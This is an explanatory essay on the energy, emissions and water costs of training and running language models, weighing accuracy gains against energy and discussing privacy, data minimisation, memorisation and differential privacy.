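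Inference can easily outweigh both. Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot, and OpenAI's chief executive gave about 0.34 for ChatGPT, according to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* At 0.3 watt-hours, about 2 billion requests would use as much electricity as the longest run. A model with 8 billion parameters should need less per request, but how much less depends on how busy the service is. In Morrison and colleagues' simulations with Llama 3.1 8B, the chip's energy per request ranged from about 0.14 watt-hours when requests arrived one a second to a thirtieth of that when they were processed in large batches.

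Estimates of how much computing goes to training and how much to inference, or running trained models, depend on whose computing they cover. In 2019, Nvidia estimated that inference made up 80 to 90% of all machine-learning work. Amazon gave a similar figure for its cloud customers, many of whom presumably trained very little. More recently, Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that training, experiments and inference each account for roughly a third of AI's power demand.

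When inference accounts for a large share of a model's energy use, a longer training run can reduce the total. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a model that uses 10% of its energy in training and 90% in inference. If doubling the training energy reduces the energy needed for inference by 20%, training rises from 10 to 20 units, inference falls from 90 to 72, and the total drops from 100 to 92. This is the best environmental argument for training a small model for a long time, but it only works if people use the small model in place of a larger one.

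Making the chips also causes emissions, but the estimates are poor because Nvidia doesn't publish the necessary data. Morrison and colleagues assumed 463 kilograms per chip, spread over a four-year life, which comes to about 7 tonnes for the longest run. Morand and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4 works out to over four times as much per chip-hour, or about 31 tonnes for the same run. In their sample of 234 models, manufacturing typically caused 23% of the total emissions and nearly all of the depletion of metals. Manufacturing's share of emissions is higher where the electricity is clean, because running the chips then causes fewer emissions.

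Water use depends on the site. Some data centres cool their chips by evaporating water, but the one where Olmo 3 was trained circulates its cooling water in a closed loop and evaporates none. The power plants supplying it still lose about 1.29 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, so the longest run would use about 840,000 litres, as much as an average American uses in a little over seven years. At the 3.1 litres per kilowatt-hour that Morrison and colleagues assumed for a data centre in Iowa, the run would use about 2 million litres.

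### Which power plants to count

Companies can report the emissions from their electricity in two ways. *Location-based* accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. *Market-based* accounting gives the company credit for clean electricity it has contracted to buy. In Iowa in 2020, the grid that supplied Google's data centre emitted 478 grams per kilowatt-hour. Patterson and colleagues arrived at 80 grams after subtracting clean power that Google had bought on the same grid for the same hour, and at zero after also counting the renewable energy Google bought to match its total consumption over the year. The reported emissions of the longest run in the example would therefore be 311 tonnes, 52 tonnes or zero, depending on the method.

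Long-term contracts help pay for new wind and solar farms, which later supply everyone on the grid, so there is good reason to report these purchases. There is less reason to report zero emissions, because annual matching lets a company use solar power bought on sunny afternoons in one state to offset electricity used on windless nights in another, when its data centre may be running mostly on gas. Matching by the hour and on the same grid removes most of this problem. A developer comparing training runs should start with the location-based figure, because it reflects differences in electricity use regardless of the company's contracts.

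Even that figure is an average, and the emissions from a new data centre can be higher because the plants that meet extra demand on the grid are often gas or coal plants. Sudden changes in power draw make this worse, since grid operators generally respond to them with fossil-fuel plants, which can start and stop quickly. Morrison and colleagues saw the power draw of their chips fall from over 600 watts to just over 100 each time the program saved a copy of the model, and then jump back.

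Choosing a cleaner grid is still one of the easiest ways to cut emissions. On the French grid used to train BLOOM, the longest run would emit 37 tonnes instead of 260, with no loss of accuracy.

### Will training's footprint shrink?

Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before the end of the decade if everyone in the field followed four practices. These were to choose efficient model designs, use chips built for machine learning, run them in efficient cloud data centres, and put those data centres where the electricity is clean. As evidence, they reported that by 2021 these practices had cut the energy needed to match the translation quality of the original 2017 Transformer by a factor of 83, and the emissions by a factor of 747.

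They also reported that machine learning accounted for 10 to 15% of Google's electricity use in one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, although it made up 70 to 80% of the company's arithmetic operations. But Google's total electricity use was growing, so a steady share meant that machine learning's use was growing too. The three weeks also came before the chatbot boom, so they provide little evidence about what happened after it.

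The evidence up to about 2022 was mixed. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 models from nine years, found no consistent rise in emissions within individual tasks, and emissions from translation models had fallen since 2019. Morand and colleagues later used Epoch AI's database of notable models and found that the energy and emissions of training grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025, even though chips became far more efficient. Emissions per model still rose when they simulated a 25% annual fall in the carbon intensity of electricity from 2019. Only about a quarter of the 897 models had enough information to analyse, and many of the chip-hours are estimates, but errors of a factor of two or three can't account for exponential growth over twelve years.

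The largest training runs show the same pattern. The energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI, while training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year. Dividing the growth in computation by the growth in efficiency suggests that the energy used by a leading run roughly triples every year. The power it draws has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.2 a year, because runs have also become longer.

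The electricity hasn't become cleaner either. Ostrovsky reports that the non-renewable share of data centres' electricity rose from roughly 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026, as companies that couldn't wait for a grid connection installed gas turbines. Patterson and colleagues did make their forecast conditional, and the field ignored their advice on location, but the other practices spread. Leading developers use specialised chips in modern data centres, and many of their models activate only some parameters for each token. Nobody measures the total footprint of training directly, and the decade isn't over, but so far there is no sign of a plateau.

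### Efficiency and the rebound effect

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This price reflects competition and cheaper chips as well as energy, but energy per task has also fallen steeply. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites Google's report that the energy used for the median Gemini text request fell by a factor of 33 in one year.

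Total energy use keeps rising even as efficiency improves. In 2025, Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argued in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* that the debate pays too little attention to what people do with the savings. The idea goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Growth in use that cancels part or all of a saving is called the *rebound effect*. If a chip does twice as much work per kilowatt-hour and people give it 50% more work, energy use falls by a quarter instead of a half. If they give it three times the original work, energy use rises by half.

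A direct rebound requires both an efficiency gain and demand that responds to it, as *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) points out. Demand for AI computing clearly has room to grow, because developers can always train a larger model or let an existing one reason for longer. There are also indirect effects, since a firm that saves money by using AI may spend it on something else that uses energy.

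OpenAI's power capacity has grown as its chips have become more efficient, but it is hard to prove that the efficiency caused the growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the power capacity of the company's data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its computing capacity grew about 17-fold. With 2023's chips, the same computing would have needed about 3.4 gigawatts. Better chips may therefore have saved 1.5 gigawatts, or there may have been a strong rebound effect, in which case OpenAI would never have bought so much computing if it had needed 2023's chips. The numbers fit both explanations. So does Morand and colleagues' finding that models trained on more efficient chips used more energy, since newer models had both better chips and bigger budgets.

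The rebound from energy savings alone is probably small. Electricity is a minor expense next to the chips, as Ostrovsky notes, so a lower power bill would hardly change how much computing a company buys. A fall in the total cost of computing matters more, and so do better models, because they attract more users. *Expert Assessment* (2025) goes further, arguing that companies systematically reinvest their efficiency gains, so that the net effect on the environment is negative. Total consumption has certainly risen, but showing that efficiency caused the rise would require an estimate of how much AI people would be using if it had stayed expensive. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford's more modest claim, that efficiency alone doesn't guarantee lower energy use, is well supported.

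Data centres still use a fairly small share of the world's electricity, but their use is growing fast. According to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in April 2026, data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. In November the agency projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for around three quarters of the increase. Data centres cause less than 1% of global carbon dioxide emissions, and AI is responsible for only part of that. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run at once. Running continuously, they would use about 260 terawatt-hours a year.

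Alarming forecasts of data centres' electricity use have proved too high before. Between 2010 and 2018, their use rose by only 6% worldwide while computing capacity grew by 550%, largely because companies moved their work from inefficient server rooms to large cloud facilities. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, doubts that this can happen again, because AI companies already use such facilities. He still expects gains from better chips and software, so he distrusts the highest projections. The forecasts he considers credible put American data centres at between 383 and 793 terawatt-hours in 2030, so even the lowest is about double the 2024 figure of about 180.

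## Comparing the accuracy gained with the energy spent

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 1.6 trillion tokens instead of 0.16 trillion takes an estimated 58.5 MWh more electricity and lowers the predicted loss by 0.142, which is about 4 MWh for each 0.01 of loss. Going from 1.6 trillion to 16 trillion tokens takes another 585 MWh and lowers the predicted loss by 0.075, or about 78 MWh for each 0.01. The same improvement therefore takes about 19 times as much energy in the second step as in the first.

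### The energy cost of the next gain

*Marginal energy* is the extra energy needed for the next gain in accuracy, or for the next fall in loss if the developer measures that instead. It rises within each step as well as between steps, so an average over a tenfold increase hides part of the rise.

| Tokens | Predicted loss | Electricity (MWh) | Extra electricity for a further 0.01 of loss (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
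| 0.16 trillion | 2.16 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.6 trillion | 2.02 | 65 | 17 |
| 16 trillion | 1.95 | 650 | 380 |

At 16 trillion tokens, a further 0.01 would take more than half as much electricity again as the whole run.

The factor of 19 depends only on the shape of the curve. Each tenfold increase in text uses ten times as much extra energy as the one before but removes 52% as much loss, so the energy used per unit of loss removed rises by a factor of 10 divided by 0.52, or about 19. The factor is 23 with the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, and 30 if the second increase removes only a third as much loss as the first. An error in the assumed utilisation would change the megawatt-hours but hardly affect the factor.

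A steep rise in marginal energy isn't enough reason to stop, because the benefit depends on how many people use the model. If a billion people use it, the extra 585 MWh comes to about 0.6 watt-hours each, roughly what Ostrovsky estimates for a single chatbot message. With only a thousand users, it comes to 585 kilowatt-hours each, about 20 days of electricity for an American household.

### Green AI

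Roy Schwartz and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers paid too little attention to this side of the comparison. They used the name "Red AI" for research that buys better results with ever more computation, and proposed "Green AI", which would judge a result by its efficiency as well as its accuracy. They summed up the cost of a result as

cost ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples and H is the number of experiments. For a language model, E is about six operations per parameter for each token, so E × D gives the familiar 6 × N × D. H covers the work that developers usually leave out of their reports. Because the three factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the cost.

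The formula is a simplification, since experiments differ in size. The final training run for Olmo 3 took about 18% of the project's chip-hours, so the whole project used as many chip-hours as five or six final runs, although it included far more than five or six experiments.

Schwartz and colleagues randomly sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences to find out what researchers were aiming for. Better accuracy was the main contribution of 90% of the papers from ACL (language processing), 80% of those from NeurIPS (machine learning) and 75% of those from CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers offered a new efficiency result. The percentages are rough because there were so few papers per conference, but the imbalance is too large to be an accident of sampling.

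They wanted every paper to report the number of operations behind its result, so that a team with a small budget could get credit for using computation efficiently. They didn't want expensive research to end. They considered much of it valuable and pointed out that many projects can reuse one costly model.

### Ruling out the wasteful options

Before weighing accuracy against energy, a developer can discard any option that another dominates. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as accurate and uses no more energy, and is better on at least one of the two. The remaining options form the *Pareto frontier*, along which higher accuracy always requires more energy.

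If the three runs in the example are the only options, all of them are on the frontier, since each longer run has a lower loss and uses more energy. But a model with 80 billion parameters, trained with the same amount of computation as the longest run, would reach a slightly lower loss. This larger model dominates the longest run if only training energy counts. It also needs ten times as much computation for each token it produces, so the longest run is on the frontier again once the developer includes the energy needed to use the model.

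*Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (Dos Santos Ferreira, Lawrence and Paleyes, 2026) describes a program that searches for the frontier. It was applied to small networks that sort the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes such as cats and trucks. The program tried 200 of 7,680 possible designs and found seven on the frontier. The most accurate of these got 76% of the test pictures right. The design that needed the most computation of all 7,680 got only 49% right.

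Some energy savings don't reduce accuracy. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues found that a server running Google's Gemma 3 model produced 38 times as many tokens per joule when it processed 831 requests at a time instead of one. Finding that setting used 18.6 watt-hours, the amount it saved over 4,802 tokens.

Reusing an existing model is another easy way to save energy, but trained models are often not shared. Hort, Grishina and Moonen (2023), in *An Exploratory Literature Study on Sharing and Energy Use of Language Models*, reviewed 293 publications on models for program code and found that only 27% shared a trained model or something similar. Anyone who wants to build on the rest has to repeat the training, which took an estimated 20 MWh for one code-completion model.

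### Diminishing returns in measured energy

The largest set of measurements concerns inference. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024), in *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, ran 1,200 image classifiers on two types of Nvidia chip and recorded the energy each used per picture. The most energy-intensive models used about 10,000 times as much as the least. Over the first tenfold increase in energy, accuracy rose from about 40% to 80%. The second brought it to 87%, the third to 90%, and the fourth added almost nothing. Each extra percentage point took about 57 times as much energy in the second tenfold increase as in the first, and about 23 times as much in the third as in the second.

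Yang and colleagues fitted a curve to the frontier of these models and calculated that a model with 100% accuracy would need 207 MWh to classify a single picture. This figure shows how steep the curve is, but it isn't a forecast, because no measured model comes near that point. Some ImageNet labels are also wrong, which makes 100% a poor target anyway. The classifiers differ in design and age, so a developer can't use the curve to predict the effect of giving one of them more computation. Changing only the software cut the energy per picture to about a quarter on average.

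The same pattern can appear within a single training run. *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks* (Tripp, Perr-Sauer et al., 2024) cites a study of speech recognisers in which half the training energy went into the final 0.3% of improvement.

The value of such a small gain depends on which mistakes it removes. *Analysing the energy impact of different optimisations for machine learning models* (Gutierrez, García and Moraga, 2022) tested models on credit-card fraud data. Hort and colleagues report that some settings in that study used 2.9 times as much energy as others and raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. On a million transactions, that means 16,000 more correct decisions. The extra energy is probably justified if those are frauds that the bank would otherwise have missed, but it may not be if they are payments that needed a second look anyway.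 Accuracy is the same in both cases. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, a program that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate but catches no fraud.

### When less data is enough

Verdecchia, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Green AI*, trained several traditional machine-learning programs to recognise spam among 5,574 text messages. They varied the share of messages used from 10% to 100% and repeated each setting 30 times. Using fewer messages cut the energy by up to 92%, with the largest saving for random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. They measured quality by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed spam and false alarms. For random forests and single decision trees, the score fell by less than 0.05 when the program had at least 20% of the data.

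Removing the least informative words also saved energy, up to 76%, and had little effect on quality for most methods.

These percentages come from tiny amounts of energy. Training a random forest on the full data took about 2 joules, so a developer would have to repeat it about two million times at the lower setting to save one kilowatt-hour. In the running example, stopping at 1.6 trillion tokens instead of 16 trillion also saves 90% of the energy, but there the saving is 585 MWh. The spam experiment still shows that using all available data can be wasteful. A developer can easily test for this by training on a fifth of the data, then two fifths, and checking whether quality is still rising.

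### Why the smallest model isn't always the cheapest

Tripp and colleagues tested whether smaller networks, which need fewer operations per example, use the least energy to reach a given loss. They ran the tests at an American government laboratory with power meters on each computer. Their data cover 63,527 training runs of simple networks on 13 datasets, and their analysis uses 40,223 of those runs. The networks ranged from 32 parameters to about 34 million.

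As the networks grew, the energy needed to reach a given loss first fell and then rose. Larger networks needed fewer passes over the data, and their extra operations used little energy as long as the numbers they used fitted into the chip's cache, a small, fast memory. Once those numbers overflowed into slower memory, each example took much more energy to process. The most efficient size was almost always within a factor of two of the size at which a cache overflowed.

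This exact rule won't help the developer in the example, whose model is about 240 times the size of the largest of these networks and doesn't fit in any cache. Above about a million parameters, energy per example grew roughly in line with size, much as it did for the two sizes of Olmo 3.

The finding also complicates the proposal to report operations instead of electricity. Schwartz and colleagues preferred operations because the count is the same on every machine, while electricity use depends on the chip. But two models with the same count can use very different amounts of energy. In *Energy Efficiency of Training Neural Network Architectures*, Xu, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023) adapted three existing image networks to two standard sets of pictures. On one set, CIFAR-10, ResNet50 needed less than a third of the operations of VGG16, yet training it in one data centre used 81% more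 electricity. ResNet50 was also only 30% accurate, compared with 62% for VGG16. Researchers normally get far better results from ResNet50, so its low accuracy probably reflects an unsuitable setup, but the comparison still shows that a model needing fewer operations can use more electricity.

Across the 1,200 models that Yang and colleagues measured, however, energy correlated strongly with the number of operations (0.87) and less strongly with the number of parameters (0.66). These results are compatible because the number of operations is a good guide to energy when models differ by factors of a hundred or a thousand, but not when a developer is choosing between two similar designs.

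Xu and colleagues compared a popular program that estimates energy use with a physical power meter and found that the program's totals were 42 to 46% too low. Its estimates put the networks in nearly the same order as the meter readings did, so such programs are adequate for comparing options but not for reporting totals.

### The case against scale

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) make the most direct challenge to long training runs and large models. They accept that scale is sometimes useful but argue that researchers, companies and reviewers have come to treat it as the main way to make progress, even though many useful tasks don't need it.

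Their evidence comes from a range of tasks, in which performance levels off at different model sizes. A 0.7-gigabyte model does well at finding objects in photographs. At two bytes per parameter, it has about 350 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as the model in the running example. For tables of business data, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and train much faster. In one study of epilepsy, logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, predicted patients' seizures as well as deep learning did. A robot that can serve dishes and do other household jobs uses a vision network with only 11 million parameters.

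A better score may also be worth nothing to the organisation that pays for it. Varoquaux and colleagues cite the travel company Booking.com, which found that beyond a certain point, improvements in its models stopped producing business value. They add that general-purpose models use more energy per request than models built for one task, so a company that sorts its incoming mail with a large chatbot may be using far more electricity than the job requires.

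They show convincingly that many valuable tasks don't need large models. They also claim to refute the assumption that scale drives improvements in performance, but their evidence doesn't support this. They point out that models of similar size differ from each other as much as models of different sizes do, which shows that design and training methods matter a great deal. It doesn't show that scale matters little, and the experiments behind the scaling laws show that it matters a lot.

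### What large general models add

That argument mostly concerns tasks defined in advance, with training examples and a clear measure of success. People also use chatbots for many other tasks. Someone might paste in a letter from a landlord, ask what it means, and then ask for a reply in another language. Nobody has trained a specialised model for that sequence, and a classifier with 350 million parameters can't do it. Developing specialised models also uses energy. A firm with fifty small tasks would need fifty sets of training examples and fifty rounds of experiments, which could easily use more energy than sending a few thousand requests to an existing general model.

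Another reply is that small gains in accuracy can matter more on long tasks. Suppose a model is writing a program in 100 steps, all of which must be right for the program to work. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing the program. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. On a test of single steps, the better model would score only 0.9 percentage points higher. On a five-step task, the two models would succeed about 95% and 99.5% of the time, so the difference would matter much less.

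The more accurate model can even save energy. If a failed attempt means starting over, the weaker model needs 2.7 attempts on average and the stronger one 1.1. The stronger model then uses less energy per finished task as long as each of its attempts takes less than about 2.5 times as much energy as one of the weaker model's.

That calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody notices them until the end. If a program can test each step as it goes, the weaker model only has to repeat about one step in a hundred, and it will usually be the more economical choice. The argument for a few extra points of accuracy is therefore strong only for long tasks whose mistakes are hard to spot. It also applies to any way of making a model more reliable. The scaling formula doesn't predict how much a 0.07 fall in loss would reduce mistakes per step, and later training might reduce them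 with less energy.

### Energy over a model's lifetime

Training a small model for longer, as Meta did with Llama 3, saves energy only if people use the model enough. With the 2022 constants, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 2.7 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 8.4 trillion have the same predicted loss.

| | 30 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
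|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2.7 trillion | 8.4 trillion |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Training computation (FLOP) | 4.9 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²³ |
| Computation per token in use (FLOP) | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |

A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes for users, compared with six for each token in training. The smaller model needs an extra 1.7 × 10²³ operations for training but saves 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations on every token it processes for users, so it breaks even after about 5 trillion of those tokens.

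If a typical request involves 1,000 tokens, that is 5 billion requests. A service with a billion users would reach that total once each user had sent five. A hospital system that handles a million requests a year would take 5,000 years, so its developer should choose the model whose training uses less energy.

The smaller model may break even sooner in electricity than in operations, because chips often use more energy per operation when a model is answering users than when it is being trained. If they use three times as much, the smaller model will have used less energy in total after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

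The choice of constants matters far more. With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the smaller model would need about 39 trillion training tokens to match the larger one, and it would break even only after about 76 trillion tokens of use. A developer who expects to serve 20 trillion tokens would therefore pick the smaller model with the 2022 constants and the larger one with the refitted constants. Before relying on either answer, the developer could train small versions of both models at the planned ratios of text to parameters and compare their losses. Both calculations also assume a fixed amount of use, although people may use a cheaper model more.

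### Errors that distort the comparison

Choosing the option with the highest ratio of accuracy to energy can favour a program that is almost always wrong. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary program that answers "goldfish" to every picture. On a test with 1,000 classes, it would be right 0.1% of the time, but its ratio would be excellent because it would use almost no energy. The ratio would also favour the shortest run in the running example, whatever accuracy the longer ones reached. The longest run uses a hundred times as much energy, so it would need a hundred times the accuracy to match the shortest run's ratio, which is impossible if the shortest run is more than 1% accurate.

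Xu and colleagues used this score to compare their networks. On CIFAR-10, VGG19 ranked above the slightly more accurate VGG16 in two data centres and below it in a third, because small differences in measured energy changed the order. A better method is to set a minimum accuracy and choose the option that reaches it with the least energy.

Dwyer (2026), in *Revisiting Training Scale*, used a more elaborate ratio. He trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 500,000, 1 million and 2 million tokens, 50 times each, and found that efficiency fell sharply as the number of tokens grew. But his measure divides the quality of the model's predictions by several quantities, including the number of tokens and the power draw, so doubling the tokens halves the score by definition if nothing else changes.

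Dwyer measures quality as the average probability that the model gives to the right token, which can't exceed 100%. A model that starts at 11.5%, as the shortest run in the running example does, could improve at most 8.7-fold even if it became a perfect predictor, so its score would have to fall after a tenfold increase in text. The very strong statistical result therefore confirms little more than the arithmetic of the formula.

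The runs were also tiny. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size would train on 22 billion tokens, 11,000 times as many as in the longest condition. These runs can't show whether more text is worth the energy at the scale where developers have to decide this.

Relying on one benchmark can also mislead, because the energy needed to gain a percentage point depends on the test. Chinchilla, for example, was far ahead of Gopher on a reading test but behind it on college mathematics. A developer who looked at only one of these tests could conclude that the change had greatly improved the model or that it had made it worse. Varoquaux and colleagues add that benchmark questions sometimes turn up in the training data, in which case part of a measured gain may come from memorization.

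Ignoring how much a model is used can reverse the result. Training the 30-billion-parameter model in the lifetime comparison takes about a quarter less computation than training the 13-billion-parameter one. But after 50 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model's total computation, including its longer training, is 44% lower.

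## Weighing privacy and other values against accuracy and energy

The extra 14.4 trillion tokens in the longest run will include names, addresses and medical histories. Stopping at 1.6 trillion saves electricity and keeps that information out of training. But protecting privacy can also use more energy, because training with the strongest technical protection for people in the data can take far more computation to reach the same accuracy.

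### Collecting only what is necessary

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), organisations may collect personal data only for specific, stated purposes. The regulation also requires *data minimisation*. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection*, this means the data must be "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. For example, a shop that delivers parcels needs a customer's address but not their date of birth.

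This is harder to apply to a language model. No single forum post is necessary, since removing one from 16 trillion tokens of text would make no measurable difference, but a model trained on no text would be useless. The 2022 scaling formula does at least give the effect of the last 14.4 trillion tokens, a fall in loss of about 0.07. Whether those tokens are necessary depends on what the model is for. A developer could more easily defend using them for a general assistant than for a program that sorts a clinic's mail.

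Removing personal details from the text protects people but saves little energy. If a filter took out 2% of the tokens in the longest run, the developer would save about 13 MWh, or nothing if it replaced them with other text. Developers can save more when a smaller sample is enough, as in Verdecchia and colleagues' spam experiment, where a fifth of the messages gave nearly the same quality.

The energy needed to remove data also depends on when the developer removes it. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased. Deleting a document before training takes almost no energy, but after training the only certain way to remove its influence is to train again without it, which would take another 650 MWh for the longest run.

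European regulators are still working out how these rules apply to AI. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* for consultation. The draft warns that developers often copy web pages in bulk without the people concerned knowing. *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines on Web Scraping for Generative AI Training*, a summary by the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, explains that developers can't treat personal data as free to use just because it is public, and that they must assess data minimisation.

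The law may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), this position would let developers use personal data to build and run AI systems without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". Many developers already rely on this basis, although its use for training is legally disputed. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Privacy campaigners object strongly, and noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change "digital expropriation". Data minimisation is a separate requirement, so developers with a legitimate interest would still have to justify how much data they use.

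### How much a model memorises

People whose text stays in the training data also risk having the model reproduce it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models repeated more of their training text word for word when the models were larger, when the text had appeared more often, and when the prompt quoted more of it.

A more recent experiment used models of the same size as the one in the running example. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They planted made-up biographies, book passages and test questions in the training data, repeating some up to 256 times. The larger models memorised passages after fewer repetitions. When the training data had 100 billion tokens and included 16 copies of a biography, an attacker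 who already knew most of the biography could get the 8-billion-parameter model to pick out the missing detail almost every time. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse.

The models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less of the same planted passages. Privacy conflicts with saving energy here, because training on more text dilutes each personal detail but uses more energy. A developer who stops at 0.16 trillion tokens protects the people whose text is left out, but may expose the others more. The extra text has to be new, though, because a developer who ran short and repeated the same 2.4 trillion tokens almost seven times would also repeat every personal detail almost seven times.

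Two other precautions take hardly any extra energy. One is to remove duplicates, which lowers memorisation and often improves performance, according to *FictionalQA* (2025). The other is to put sensitive text early in the run. Wei and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised, by the end of training, passages planted only in the first quarter. Planting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout.

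A model can't memorise everything, because its parameters hold a limited amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 29 billion bits for the model in the example. At a loss of about 2, storing ordinary text exactly takes roughly 3 bits per token, so the model could hold at most about 10 billion tokens word for word. That is 6% of the text in the shortest run and 0.06% of the text in the longest. Morris and colleagues conclude that most modern models are trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average text was part of it.

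But 10 billion tokens would still fill about 75,000 books, and the text a model memorises isn't typical of its training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, however, could reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words. Copies and quotations of that book are presumably all over the web. A model could similarly memorise a private person's address if it appears on hundreds of copied pages.

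Some apparent memorisation is only good prediction, since a model may complete a common phrase correctly without having stored any particular example of it. In experiments with artificial languages, *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger training sets increased memorisation when it was measured by how many strings a model predicts well, but not necessarily when the measure allowed for what the model could have predicted anyway. The distinction matters less for a phone number, which nobody can work out from general knowledge.

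### Limiting the effect of one person's data

Removing duplicates makes leaks less likely but doesn't guarantee privacy. *Differential privacy* gives a mathematical guarantee by limiting how much one person's data can change the trained model. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* lists it among the measures developers should consider.

Suppose a hospital could train a model either with or without one patient's record. Training involves chance, so either version could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires that for any set of possible results,

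probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

and the same must hold with the two versions swapped. A smaller *epsilon* (ε) means stronger protection. *Delta* (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. The table ignores delta and considers an observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the hospital used the record.

| Epsilon | Largest ratio between the probabilities | Most certain the observer can become |
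|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% |

These are worst cases, so a model with an epsilon of 10 may leak very little in practice even though the guarantee is weak.

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe the usual way to train such a model:

1. The program picks a random batch of examples and works out how each one, taken separately, would change the parameters.
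2. It *clips* these corrections, which means scaling down any that exceed a fixed limit. A correction five times too large is divided by five.
3. It averages the clipped corrections and adds random noise to hide the effect of any single example.
4. It applies the result to the model and repeats the process with a new batch.

Each step reveals a little more about the data, so a separate calculation adds up the total privacy loss. Developers usually choose epsilon and the number of steps in advance, then work out how much noise they need.

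### Why private training needs larger batches

The noise has to hide one example, however many others are in the batch. Averaging over a larger batch therefore makes the noise smaller compared with what the examples have in common. The total noise in one update, as a multiple of the clipping limit, is roughly

σ × √N / B

where σ is the noise setting, N the number of parameters and B the number of examples in the batch.

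Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, used differential privacy from the start of its training. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a noise setting of 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. The noise therefore came to about 4% of the clipping limit. With the same setting and only 1,000 sequences, it would have been 19 times the limit, far larger than the corrections themselves. Larger models are also harder to train privately because every parameter gets its own noise.

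Larger batches require more computation for each update and use each person's data more often, and the more frequent use weakens privacy faster unless the dataset grows too. McKenna and colleagues found that increasing only the batch size or only the amount of data brought diminishing returns, while increasing both kept reducing the noise.

Formal privacy can therefore conflict with data minimisation. McKenna and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a 1-billion-parameter model well with data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10, and 10²³ FLOP. The finished model would reveal little about any one of them, but the developer would first have to collect all their data and keep it safe.

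### How much extra energy privacy takes

In *Towards Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Naidu, Diddee and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an older language model, to sort news articles by topic. They measured how many passes over the data and how much energy it needed to reach 52% accuracy.

| Epsilon | Passes over the data | Electricity (Wh) | Carbon dioxide (grams) |
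|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 6 | 16 | 8.5 |
| 15 | 7 | 107 | 56.9 |
| 5 | 9 | 151 | 80.9 |
| 2 | 12 | 181 | 96.6 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 287 | 153.6 |

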